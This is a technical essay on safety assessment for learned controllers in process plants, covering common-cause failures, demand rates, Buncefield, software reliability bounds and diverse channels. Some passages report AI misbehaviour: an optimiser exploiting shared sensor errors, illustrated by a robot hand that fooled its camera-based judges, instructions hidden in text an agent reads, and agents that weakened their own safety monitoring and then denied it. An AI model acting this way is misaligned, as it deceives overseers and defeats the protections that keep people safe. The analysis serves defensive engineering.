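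IEC accepts that cost matters and notes that, in many countries, owners can add risk reduction until the cost becomes disproportionate to the improvement. Whether a redesign is justified therefore depends partly on when it is considered. A thicker vessel adds a modest cost while the plant is still being designed, but may require a major project once the plant is running.

But better average control can't close a gap like the tank's. If retraining cut the wrong closures from ten a year to one, it would reduce them by a factor of 10 when a factor of 1,000 is needed. Redesigning the plant can also let engineers make more use of learning. Once the vessel can withstand the full supply pressure, they can let the controller work closer to the old pressure limit and retrain it without reopening that part of the safety analysis.

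On an existing plant, I would expect the owner to change the task before the steel.

The learned controller can continue to operate the liquid valve and advise on pressure targets, while a conventional loop that it cannot access takes back control of the gas valve. This change and the added independent alarm together bring the tank within its limit without a new vessel.

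## Does the protection stay independent of the learned controller?

A vessel strong enough for the full supply pressure will contain it whatever the controller does. Almost every other arrangement relies on the protection working as often when the learned controller errs as at any other time. The risk calculation for the separator tank multiplies the rate of wrong gas-valve closures, one a year, by the probabilities that the shutdown fails (0.01) and that the relief valve fails (0.1). A learned controller can make any of these three numbers too low.

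| How independence fails | Example on the tank | Error in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensors or valves | One transmitter serves both the controller and the shutdown | One fault causes the demand and also disables the shutdown |
| Extra demands | The controller closes the gas valve ten times a year | The frequency of the cause is ten times too low |
| Hazards missing from the specification | The controller runs the tank fuller than the hazard study assumed | The shutdown works as designed, but too late |
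| Shared networks and access rights | An agent can change the trip limit | An error or intruder on the control side can disable the shutdown |
| Shared maintenance or management | One technician miscalibrates both transmitters | The two fail together more often than multiplication predicts |

Extra demands on the protection system differ somewhat from the other cases, because the shutdown and the relief valve may still fail independently of each other. But the analyst has to assume a demand rate, and a learned controller can change the actual rate without altering any protective device.

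### Ten demands a year

If the learned controller wrongly closes the gas valve ten times a year instead of once, the expected rate of overpressure becomes 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000.

That estimate is too pessimistic if operators notice missed demands, because at ten demands a year a missed demand usually reveals a hidden failure before the next test does. With the failure rates used earlier, the tank's chain of transmitter, logic unit and valve fails dangerously 4.1 times per million hours, or about 0.036 times a year. If operators notice and repair each failure after the first missed demand, the shutdown misses at most 0.036 demands a year. With the relief valve behind it, overpressure occurs no more than about once in 280 years. The figure of once in 100 years applies if the relief valve protects the tank, nobody investigates why the shutdown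 did not act, and production continues.

Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) found in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* that the standard formulas for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) remain usable in this mode but become "exceedingly conservative". Hokstad (2014) derived an average PFD in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* that depends on the demand rate when each demand also serves as a test. HSE guidance based on an older edition of IEC 61508 restricts the usual equations to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands for every test.

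A higher demand rate also changes what the owner has to build. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, point out that above one demand a year IEC 61511 permits either PFD or the hourly failure rate, without guidance on which to choose. The choice can change the required SIL. The tank's shutdown is allowed to miss 0.01 demands a year, because the relief valve stops nine out of ten of the resulting events. At ten demands a year, that is a PFD of 0.001, which is SIL 2. The equivalent hourly rate is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is SIL 1. If the owner chooses SIL 2, IEC 61511 requires the function to survive the failure of any one device at this demand rate, so the tank needs a second inlet valve.

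More frequent testing is an easy remedy at one demand a year, but it becomes impractical as demands become more frequent. In Lundteigen and colleagues' flare system example, the safety valve needs nearly two tests for every demand to meet its PFD target, or 18 tests a year at ten demands and 36 at 20. Because tests wear out the equipment, Lundteigen and colleagues suggest also giving credit for successful responses to real demands, and they want the industry to agree on how to do it.

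### One transmitter for two jobs

Now return the tank to one wrong closure a year, but let the controller and the shutdown share a pressure transmitter. As in the first section, a transmitter stuck at a low reading makes the controller close the gas valve and leaves only the relief valve to act. This one sticks once in 50 years instead of once in ten:

0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 overpressures a year

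Adding this to the existing 0.001 gives 0.003 per year, or once in 333 years, so a device that most technicians would never see fail has tripled the risk. A safety filter that reads the same transmitter would not help, for the same reason as with the storage tank's level sensor.

Fitting a second transmitter removes most, but not all, of this risk. The two may come from the same factory, be exposed to the same cold wind and get the same wrong calibration. Engineers use the beta factor to quantify the risk of such shared failures.

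### The beta factor

The beta-factor model splits a device's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for failures that affect only that device and βλ for failures that also affect its partner. If β is 10 per cent, one failure in ten disables both.

This small share soon dominates the result. Suppose the tank has two shutdown valves in series on the inlet, either of which can stop the flow. Each has three hidden dangerous failures per million hours, and technicians test both once a year. The chance that both have failed when a demand comes is approximately

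PFD ≈ β × λτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

where τ is the test interval. A single valve has a PFD of 0.013.

| β | PFD of the pair | Improvement over one valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.00023 | 57 times |
| 5% | 0.00087 | 15 times |
| 12% | 0.0018 | 7 times |

However good the valves are, the pair can't be more than 1/β times better than a single valve.

Values of β usually come from judgement. A checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic units and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, compared such figures with some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. They estimated β at 12 per cent for shutdown valves, 15 per cent for transmitters and 20 per cent for fire dampers, compared with 5 or 6 per cent in a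 2013 data handbook. They conclude that earlier predictions for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic.

The reviewers' figures are also uncertain. Among 346 level transmitters, they found 54 hidden dangerous failures, 13 of which came from three events. One event disabled nine transmitters. Depending on the formula, β for these transmitters is 13, 18 or 24 per cent. The reviewers also counted similar devices that failed together in different safety functions, which may overstate β for a pair within the same function. Some facilities had no common-cause failures for a type of device, while others had a disproportionately high number.

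Applying the model to separate control and safety transmitters on the tank gives the following, if each sticks low once in 50 years.

| Arrangement | Added overpressures per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared transmitter | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Two transmitters, β = 15% | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Two transmitters, β = 5% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

A separate transmitter is clearly worth its price. Even with one, the tank is still slightly above its limit of 0.001, because the original calculation had no margin for common-cause failures.

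### Does an optimiser fit a model made for random faults?

The beta factor accounts only for device failures. A learned controller can defeat two protection layers even when every device is working, and better training may make this more likely.

Suppose the controller's pressure transmitter and the safety transmitter both connect to the tank near the gas outlet, where fast-moving gas makes them read 2 bar low at high flow. The controller's score rewards throughput and penalises any reading above 68 bar. Training will tend to push the controller towards high flow, where the real pressure can reach 70 bar without a penalty. The safety transmitter has the same error, so a shutdown set at 70 bar acts at a real pressure of 72 bar. Neither transmitter has failed, and both would pass a test in which a technician applies a known pressure.

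An optimiser can also pick out sensor errors when there is no such pattern to learn. For example, ten tanks might be at the same true pressure, with random transmitter errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 bar. An optimiser that sends extra gas to the tank with the lowest reading will choose one that reads, on average, about 1.5 bar too low, because the lowest reading comes from the transmitter with the most negative error.

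Timing also matters. Suppose the inlet valve sticks more often in the cold, so that the shutdown's PFD is 0.025 for three winter months and 0.005 for the rest of the year. The yearly average is 0.01, as in the original table. If the learned controller pushes production hardest in winter, when gas sells for more, and all the wrong closures occur then, the PFD that applies is 0.025. Overpressure then occurs at two and a half times the frequency calculated in the table, although both averages used there are correct.

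Some of these effects resemble cascading failures, in which one component changes the conditions for others until they fail too. A controller that raises the flow may bring more sand through the pipe and erode the gas valve and the shutdown valve together. Hauge and colleagues left cascading failures out of their count because they don't fit the available models and rarely show up in maintenance records. They also left out logic units because the facilities had no dedicated tags for them. Their β values therefore don't cover controllers, whether conventional or learned.

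No published plant experiment seems to measure how often an optimiser exploits a sensor error shared with the safety system. The behaviour is well known from simulations. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot hand that was trained to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The trained policy placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This shows that training can produce a policy that exploits a gap between what a sensor shows and what is true, but it doesn't provide a rate that an analyst could use for a tank.

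If a learned controller shares a sensor's blind spot with the shutdown, raising β to account for it would be guesswork. It would be better to give the controller its own row in the risk table, with no credit for the shutdown. Hauge and colleagues suggest a similar treatment for a different problem. At one facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew hydraulic power from one recently overhauled unit, and air had probably remained in the lines. Hauge and colleagues say that an analyst should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure.

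### Hazards that nobody specified

The layers on a plant usually share their hazard study. If the study omits a hazard, all the layers may fail to protect against it, even if they have nothing else in common.

The worn valve seal described earlier is a slow example. A faster one involves the liquid level in the tank. Suppose a learned policy that controls both pressure and level starts to smooth the outflow by keeping the tank much fuller than operators used to. The level stays below its alarm, but the space left for gas halves. If the gas valve then closes when it shouldn't, the pressure rises by 0.4 bar a second instead of 0.2. The time from the trip at 70 bar to the vessel's limit of 80 bar falls from 50 seconds to 25, so a shutdown that takes 30 seconds finishes too late.

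If a tenth of the wrong closures happen when the tank is this full, they add 0.01 overpressures a year (0.1 × 1 × 0.1), which is ten times the tolerable total. Replacing the shutdown with one that never fails would not prevent these overpressures.

Reliability data can't reveal this kind of gap. The team has to ask which combinations of conditions the new controller will steer the plant toward, including ones where each reading looks normal on its own.

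### Networks and access rights

An analyst can include security in a layer of protection analysis by treating a successful attack as another way for a layer to fail. Tantawy and colleagues note that the route through the control system, described in the first section, may be easier than a direct attack on the safety system, which already trusts messages from the control side. Leaving out attacks that begin in the safety system, their formula for losing both reduces to

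P(both) = B × (S + L − S × L)

where B is the probability that an intruder takes over the control system directly, S is the same for the safety system, and L is the probability of getting across the link.

If, for illustration, B is 0.1 and S is 0.001, the probability of losing both is 0.0001 with no link. With a link that an intruder can cross one time in five, it is about 0.02, or 200 times higher. Making the safety system twice as hard to attack directly would barely change that figure, so the money is better spent on the link.

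Learned controllers affect the formula in two ways. An agent that reads shift logs and requests gives intruders another way in, because they can hide instructions in the text. An agent that goes wrong without an intruder is already on the control system, so B offers no protection and safety depends entirely on what the agent can reach from there.

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reaching it through the company's office network and an engineering workstation. Srinivasan and Karimi list the result as an accidental shutdown, and write that the incident challenged the general belief that the safety system will prevent damage even if somebody takes over the control system. The attack shows that a person with enough skill can cross from the control system to the safety system. It gives little evidence of how often a learned controller would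 do so by mistake, since the intruders set out to reach the safety system and no learned controller was involved.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. These agents were writing software, not running a plant, but the incidents justify denying agents write access to trip limits, bypasses and safety logic.

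Whether the protection stays independent of the learned controller depends only partly on which of the four layouts described earlier the plant uses. Even with an air gap between them, a technician's laptop can carry a bad file from one to the other.

### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot north of London had two separate devices to prevent a tank from overflowing, and both failed on the same night in December 2005. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, which consists of the two British regulators responsible for major hazard sites.

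Tank 912 was filling with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge sent the tank's level to the control room and operated three alarms. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the pipeline valves. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising and none of the three alarms could sound. The switch failed too. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at about 05:37. By the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

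On paper, the switch was independent of the gauge, with its own sensing element and its own connection to the valves. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering and left it off. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about 50 times a year. Nobody established why, and the operations manager did not know how often it was happening.

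The two weaknesses also made each other worse. The Competent Authority observes that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often left inoperable. A risk table that listed a separate failure probability for each would have made the site look safer than it was.

Supervisors had meanwhile begun to use the protection as part of ordinary control. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, tank space was short, and they sometimes let the level rise past the high alarm or even the high-high alarm. Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. As at Texas City, they were relying on a reading that no longer matched the liquid level.

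An optimiser rewarded for throughput would have the same incentive to use up the margin below each alarm. Beyond that, Buncefield is weak evidence about learned controllers, because the depot had none and one accident is not enough to estimate β. A learned controller might have detected that the level stayed flat while petrol flowed in, or it might have learned to ignore flat readings after training on months of records from a sticking gauge.

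### Which defences have evidence behind them?

Separate sensors have the best support, including a large advantage in the arithmetic above. The maintenance records show what to watch for, such as one person calibrating every transmitter on a vessel. Support for using different types of sensor is more mixed. Hauge and colleagues consider two measuring principles valuable for liquid level, because changes in the liquid's density can upset one of them. They expect less benefit for pressure transmitters and valves. They also warn that technicians know each device less well when a plant has many kinds, which can introduce new errors. On the tank, it would make sense to measure level by two principles, and to focus on separate connections and separate calibration for the pressure transmitters.

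A learned controller's developers may want the safety transmitter's reading as an input, but a policy that trains on both transmitters' readings can learn the errors of both. Conventional logic can compare the two transmitters without passing the safety reading to the policy or including it in the score. Such comparisons help only if somebody sets them up. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that Buncefield's gauge system could compare the intended movement of fuel with the actual change in level and raise an alarm, but apparently nobody had configured the function correctly for Tank 912.

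The case for one-way data flow is mainly theoretical. In the formula from Tantawy and colleagues, L is zero when the link carries no data into the safety system. A data diode doesn't prevent extra demands on the safety system or a shared blind spot in the sensors, and a shared engineering workstation would bypass it.

Counting trips after commissioning takes little effort and tests the assumed demand rate directly. If the true rate is one a year, four or more trips in the first year would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to stop and look for the cause. A year without trips is weaker evidence, because a plant with a true rate of three a year still has a 5 per cent chance of having one. The team should therefore also count high alarms, relief valve openings and interventions by a filter, since these happen more often and so show a change sooner. The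 Norwegian reviews are an encouraging precedent, because meetings of three to five days, in which the plant's own specialists went through each maintenance notification, were enough to show that the usual β values were too low.

Repeating the hazard study after retraining has the least evidence behind it. Nobody appears to have compared plants that do this with plants that don't. The argument for it rests on accidents at plants that changed without updating their analysis. At Buncefield, the contractor replaced the high-level switches in 2004 without formally reviewing how the change would affect testing, and nobody had carried out a risk assessment of control room operations.

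A full study can take a team weeks, which is hard to fit with monthly retraining. A workable compromise is to run the new version on a simulator first and record the pressures, levels, flows and valve movements it produces. If these all fall within the combinations the last study covered, the team can confirm the old conclusions quickly. If the new version keeps the tank fuller, moves a valve more often or runs closer to a limit, the team should reopen the affected parts of the study before the controller goes back to the plant.

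## How low a failure rate can be shown for a learned component?

If failures are independent, an analyst can multiply their probabilities, but each probability still has to be estimated. A newly trained network has no service records like those used to estimate a transmitter's failure rate, so engineers have to start by testing it and counting the failures.

### Three divided by the number of tests

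Suppose the camera function that stops the robot has passed n tests without a failure. If its true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all was (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would have made such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same rule gave the earlier limit of about 3 per cent for the 98 operator drills. For a controller that runs continuously, we count hours instead of tests, so T hours without a dangerous failure support an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour.

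| Upper bound | Failure-free record needed | One plant | 100 identical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD of 0.01 | 300 demands | 300 years | 3 years |
| PFD of 0.001 | 3,000 demands | 3,000 years | 30 years |
| PFD of 0.0001 | 30,000 demands | 30,000 years | 300 years |
| 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 failure in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years | 3.4 years |
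| 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years | 34 years |

The first three rows assume that each plant waits for real demands, which occur once a year. Engineers can stage tests of a camera much faster, but they must count events rather than images. If a worker kneels behind a pallet for ten seconds, a camera taking 30 images a second records 300 images of one test. The tests must also contain the same mix of conditions as real service, because even 300 tests with a clean lens don't measure how the camera performs when steam covers the lens.

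Pooling records from 100 plants cuts the time needed to show a given failure rate by a factor of 100 only if all the plants run the same version of the controller under similar conditions. If each plant trains its own copy, there are 100 different controllers, each with a short record. Even with one shared version, records from 99 plants that never receive a large slug of liquid don't show how the controller will respond at the plant that does.

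One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A camera that fails once in 300 tests therefore has a bound of about 0.016, and it needs about 470 tests in total to get back to 0.01. This calculation applies only if the engineers leave the network unchanged, because retraining it to correct the failure produces a new network with no test record.

Monthly retraining makes the problem much worse. A month has about 730 hours, so one plant can't show a rate below one failure in about 240 hours, or ten days, before the next version arrives. A hundred plants sharing each version could show a rate of one failure in about 24,000 hours, which is still more than four times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

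### The two papers of 1993

The rule of three is old statistics. Two papers published in 1993 turned it into an argument about what anyone can claim for software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the kind of target set for aircraft. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

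Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for process plants. Software that makes decisions less often needs far fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their aircraft target requires 1.1 million years of testing for software that makes ten decisions a second, but only 16 days for software that makes one a month. An optimiser that sets a pressure target every few minutes falls between the two. Butler and Finelli warned against taking much comfort from this, because each test of a slow system usually takes longer, and someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

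Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that software with t₀ failure-free hours will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

To an observer with no other evidence, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a one in 11 chance of running another 10,000. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

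Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose programmers did this. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared early, and the remaining ones were rare and hard to find. They also point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, so only another long run without failures can give confidence in a repair. This risk is more serious for a network than for the programs of 1993, because retraining may change every parameter.

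Both papers show that nobody can establish a very low failure rate by testing a system before it goes into service. They do not prove that software is unreliable. US telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

### Starting from evidence other than tests

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. They may have analysed its code, or seen a similar version work elsewhere. Bayesian inference lets an assessor express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

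Bayesian inference normally requires a complete prior, which few assessors can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior, such as the probability that the PFD is below 0.0001. Its result is the worst one produced by any prior that agrees with these statements.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing this caution requires. In its example, an assessor wants a 99 per cent probability that a piece of software will handle its next 46 demands. Under a conventional prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. A conservative assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or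 higher, and needs 46,861 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the conventional assessment and 52,320 for the conservative one.

Strong prior evidence, by contrast, reduces the number of clean demands required. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the software has no faults, and assumes nothing about how likely it is to fail if it does have faults. Salako and Muhammad's formula for this case then requires only about 160 clean demands for the same 99 per cent. But a single failure proves that the software has a fault. Because the assessor has assumed nothing about how likely faulty software is to fail, the guaranteed probability then falls to zero, however many demands the software has handled.

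That case explains why the method helps a simple shutdown program much more than a camera network. A reviewer can read 50 lines of logic and be 90 per cent sure that they are correct. But a network that misses one person in 1,000 in its own validation tests is already known to be imperfect, so the assessor can use only priors that save little testing.

The calculation also assumes that demands are independent and equally likely to cause a failure. In a plant, a dirty lens or an unusual feed can make failure more likely on many consecutive demands. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conservative result significantly.

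### Simulating the rare cases

Computers are now fast enough to remove much of the waiting. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, 1,000 copies of it cover 30 million plant hours in 30 hours. That would be enough to bound the failure rate at one in 10 million hours if the simulator matched the plant perfectly.

Rare-event sampling reduces the work further by simulating mostly dangerous conditions. Suppose a large slug of liquid reaches the separator tank in one start-up out of 10,000. Engineers can put a slug into every simulated start-up and correct for its rarity afterwards. If the learned controller handles 300 slugs without a failure, its probability of failing when a slug arrives is below 0.01, so slugs cause failures in fewer than 0.01 × 0.0001 of start-ups, or one in a million. Random simulation would need 3 million start-ups to support the same bound.

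That result depends on the assumed frequency of slugs. If they really occur in one start-up out of 1,000, the bound is ten times too low. The bound also covers only failures that involve slugs. To show that the controller also fails less than once in a million ordinary start-ups, the engineers need to simulate 3 million ordinary start-ups or find a separate reason to rule such failures out.

Another technique, called splitting, estimates the probability of failure in stages. The computer simulates the plant until the pressure reaches 62 bar in some runs, makes many copies of those runs, continues them until some reach 64 bar, and so on. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six stages, the probability of failure is one in a million, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it. Splitting works well when danger builds up gradually. But a network can jump from a good command to a bad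 one after a tiny change in its inputs, and then the earlier stages don't help to find the failure. Littlewood and Strigini described this difficulty for ordinary software, which fails more often on particular combinations of events than under some measurable stress.

Some of the best-known results come from automated driving. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations, then corrected for how rarely these occur. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A factor of 1,000 would cut the 3,400 years in the table to 3.4, but only if someone had modelled the plant's upsets as thoroughly as Feng and colleagues modelled traffic.

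When computing is cheap, doubts about the simulator limit how low a failure rate can be shown. In their review *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap simulated testing makes it more important that the test equipment, and the program that judges the answers, can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits a condition that would make the controller fail on one demand in 100. That doubt alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, to the PFD, and running more simulations would not reduce it.

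### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. For a learned policy on the tank, engineers might want to prove that whenever the pressure reading is above 66 bar, the policy opens the gas valve at least 60 per cent, whatever the liquid level.

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and otherwise output zero. A verifier can check those two cases separately for each unit, but 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Practical verifiers therefore calculate upper and lower limits for each unit's output and split into cases only where the limits are too loose to give an answer.

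In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 units. A newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle much larger networks, including some image networks with millions of parameters. But proofs for image networks typically show only that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer. They can't show that the camera finds every kneeling worker, because nobody can write down which images contain one.

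A controller for the tank is a better candidate because it has two or three inputs, all with physical meaning. But the proof about the valve at 66 bar doesn't show that the tank stays safe, because the policy might close the valve at 60 bar and leave too little time to recover. Showing that the tank stays safe requires a proof about how the network and the plant behave together over time. Standard test problems for such proofs have up to about a dozen state variables, compared with 41 for the simulated reactor and distillation column mentioned earlier. Language-model agents, with billions of parameters and commands in words, are far outside this range.

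A proof also covers only the mathematical description of the plant, so a false sensor reading can defeat its guarantee, just as it can defeat a safety filter. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to proofs about ordinary software, and noted that proofs can contain errors. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. An analyst therefore has no record from which to take a proof's failure probability for a risk table.

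Even so, verification offers more than the other methods here for a small policy with a few physical inputs. It can rule out a whole class of bad commands, and engineers can repeat it automatically after each retraining.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can try to use a network only where its test results apply, instead of showing that it is right everywhere. They can do this with a detector like the camera monitor described earlier, which stops the robot when an image looks unlike the training data.

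Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000, and 80 per cent of the misses involve unfamiliar images. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those leaves 4 per cent of the original misses, plus the 20 per cent that involve familiar images, so the PFD falls from 0.001 to 0.00024. Even a perfect detector would reduce it only to 0.0002, a fifth of its original value.

The 95 per cent figure also needs evidence. By the rule of three, the detector would have to catch about 60 independent unfamiliar failures without a miss, and these would have to represent conditions the designers have not yet imagined. The pedestrian monitor described earlier caught 29 of 31 failures, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 19 per cent.

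*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proved that, in the general case, no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs without some assumption about what they look like. Designers can make such an assumption more easily for a pressure reading, which they can compare with the range of the training data, than for a camera image.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it checks a policy's inputs every second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it will hand control to the fallback more than eight times a day. The plant's operators will probably ask for a less sensitive setting.

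### Records from service

Some standards accept a long and successful record in service, called "proven in use", as evidence for a component. In their 2020 comparison of safety concepts, Morikawa and Matsubara rated this route among the least costly and difficult for learned components. However, the software and processor must stay exactly the same throughout, with no relearning, and the record must be long, for example a year or more under IEC 61508.

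The rule of three applies to these records as well, so a year without a failure on one plant supports a bound of only one failure in about 2,900 hours, or four months. A year without a failure on 100 plants supports one in 290,000 hours, or 33 years, provided that somebody would have noticed every failure. If an operator corrects a bad valve position and the log doesn't show it, the controller will look more reliable than it was. A vendor can make its record more complete by logging each override, rejected command and return to the fallback, along with the network version.

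Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest borrowing a method from a technical specification for safety sensors. Engineers measure a network's errors, for example in estimating distance, fit a normal distribution to them, and use it to calculate how often an error would exceed the safe range. For SIL 3, the specification allows this on at most one measurement in 40 million.

Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the measured errors can give a very low failure rate from a modest amount of data, but the result depends on the shape of the curve. On a bell curve, an error that occurs once in 40 million measurements is more than five standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 10,000 measurements will usually contain nothing beyond about four. A network that estimates most distances within a few centimetres may also occasionally mistake a reflection for a wall. A bell curve fitted to its usual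 errors does not account for that kind of mistake, and the sample may not contain an example.

### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

The most useful way round the limit is to pair the complex component with a much simpler one, rather than try to show a lower failure rate for the complex component alone. This approach came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) had to be shown to be no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

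Engineers can't multiply the PFDs of two complex systems to get the probability that both fail, because both tend to fail on the same hard demands, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Testing can't establish how often this happens. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

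Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They don't ask how often it fails, but how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". If p_A is the complex channel's PFD and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

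PFD of the pair ≤ p_A × p_B

The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect channel never fails, so this can happen only if the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. They can then multiply the complex channel's probability of failure by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, because imperfection is a permanent property of the channel and doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is.

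Some causes, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs, can still defeat both channels, so the assessor adds a term C for them. If p_A is 0.001, p_B is 0.01 and C is 0.00001, the PFD of the pair is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or 0.00002. Testing can support the value of p_A, and analysis of a very simple design can support the value of p_B. The assessor does not have to show a figure close to 0.00002 for either channel alone.

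The result strongly favours putting a simple, conventional safety channel beside a learned one. Suppose a learned function with a PFD of 0.01, shown by 300 clean tests, works alongside a few lines of verified logic with a 1 per cent chance of imperfection. With the same C, the pair has a PFD of about 0.00011. This calculation would not work with a second network in place of the verified logic, because nobody could credibly claim that the network was perfect.

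But the simple channel has to recognise the same danger as the learned one. It can do this for high pressure in the tank by comparing the reading with a limit. No simple device can find the worker kneeling behind the pallet, which is why the plant used a learned camera. The result is therefore hardest to apply where plants most need learned protection.

Littlewood and Rushby also leave out hardware failures, so the analyst must add them back, and on the tank a sticking valve contributes far more than any fault in the logic. Shared sensors belong in C and can easily account for most of it. British nuclear safety practice is to claim no less than 0.00001 for common causes, whatever the analysis shows.

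A perfect channel may also be monitoring the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above that threshold as a sign of faulty data. It triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' instrument screens went blank for a time. A similar check in a plant might reject a correct pressure reading because it was rising implausibly fast, just when a runaway reaction had begun.

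### Ordinary software has the same problem

Supporters of learned components can fairly reply that nobody can test conventional safety software to a PFD of 0.0001 either, yet assessors approve it every year. The assessors rely largely on process evidence, checking that the developers used the specifications, reviews and tests that the standard prescribes for the SIL. Supporters argue that if this evidence is good enough for a shutdown program, it should be good enough for a network developed with equal care.

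Process evidence is weak even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, that is 92 per cent. By 2011 they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its practices showed about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, although it also states that such reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

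Some engineers conclude that failure probabilities are the wrong tool. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built for random hardware failures neither measure the safety of software nor uncover the design problems that cause its systematic failures. At a German process-industry meeting recorded in Pepperl+Fuchs' *3. SIL-Slam* (2022), Marco Knödler asked whether a network's errors could be given a share of a safety function's probability of failure on demand (PFD), as a valve's failures are, and answered with the motto "better systematically right than randomly wrong".

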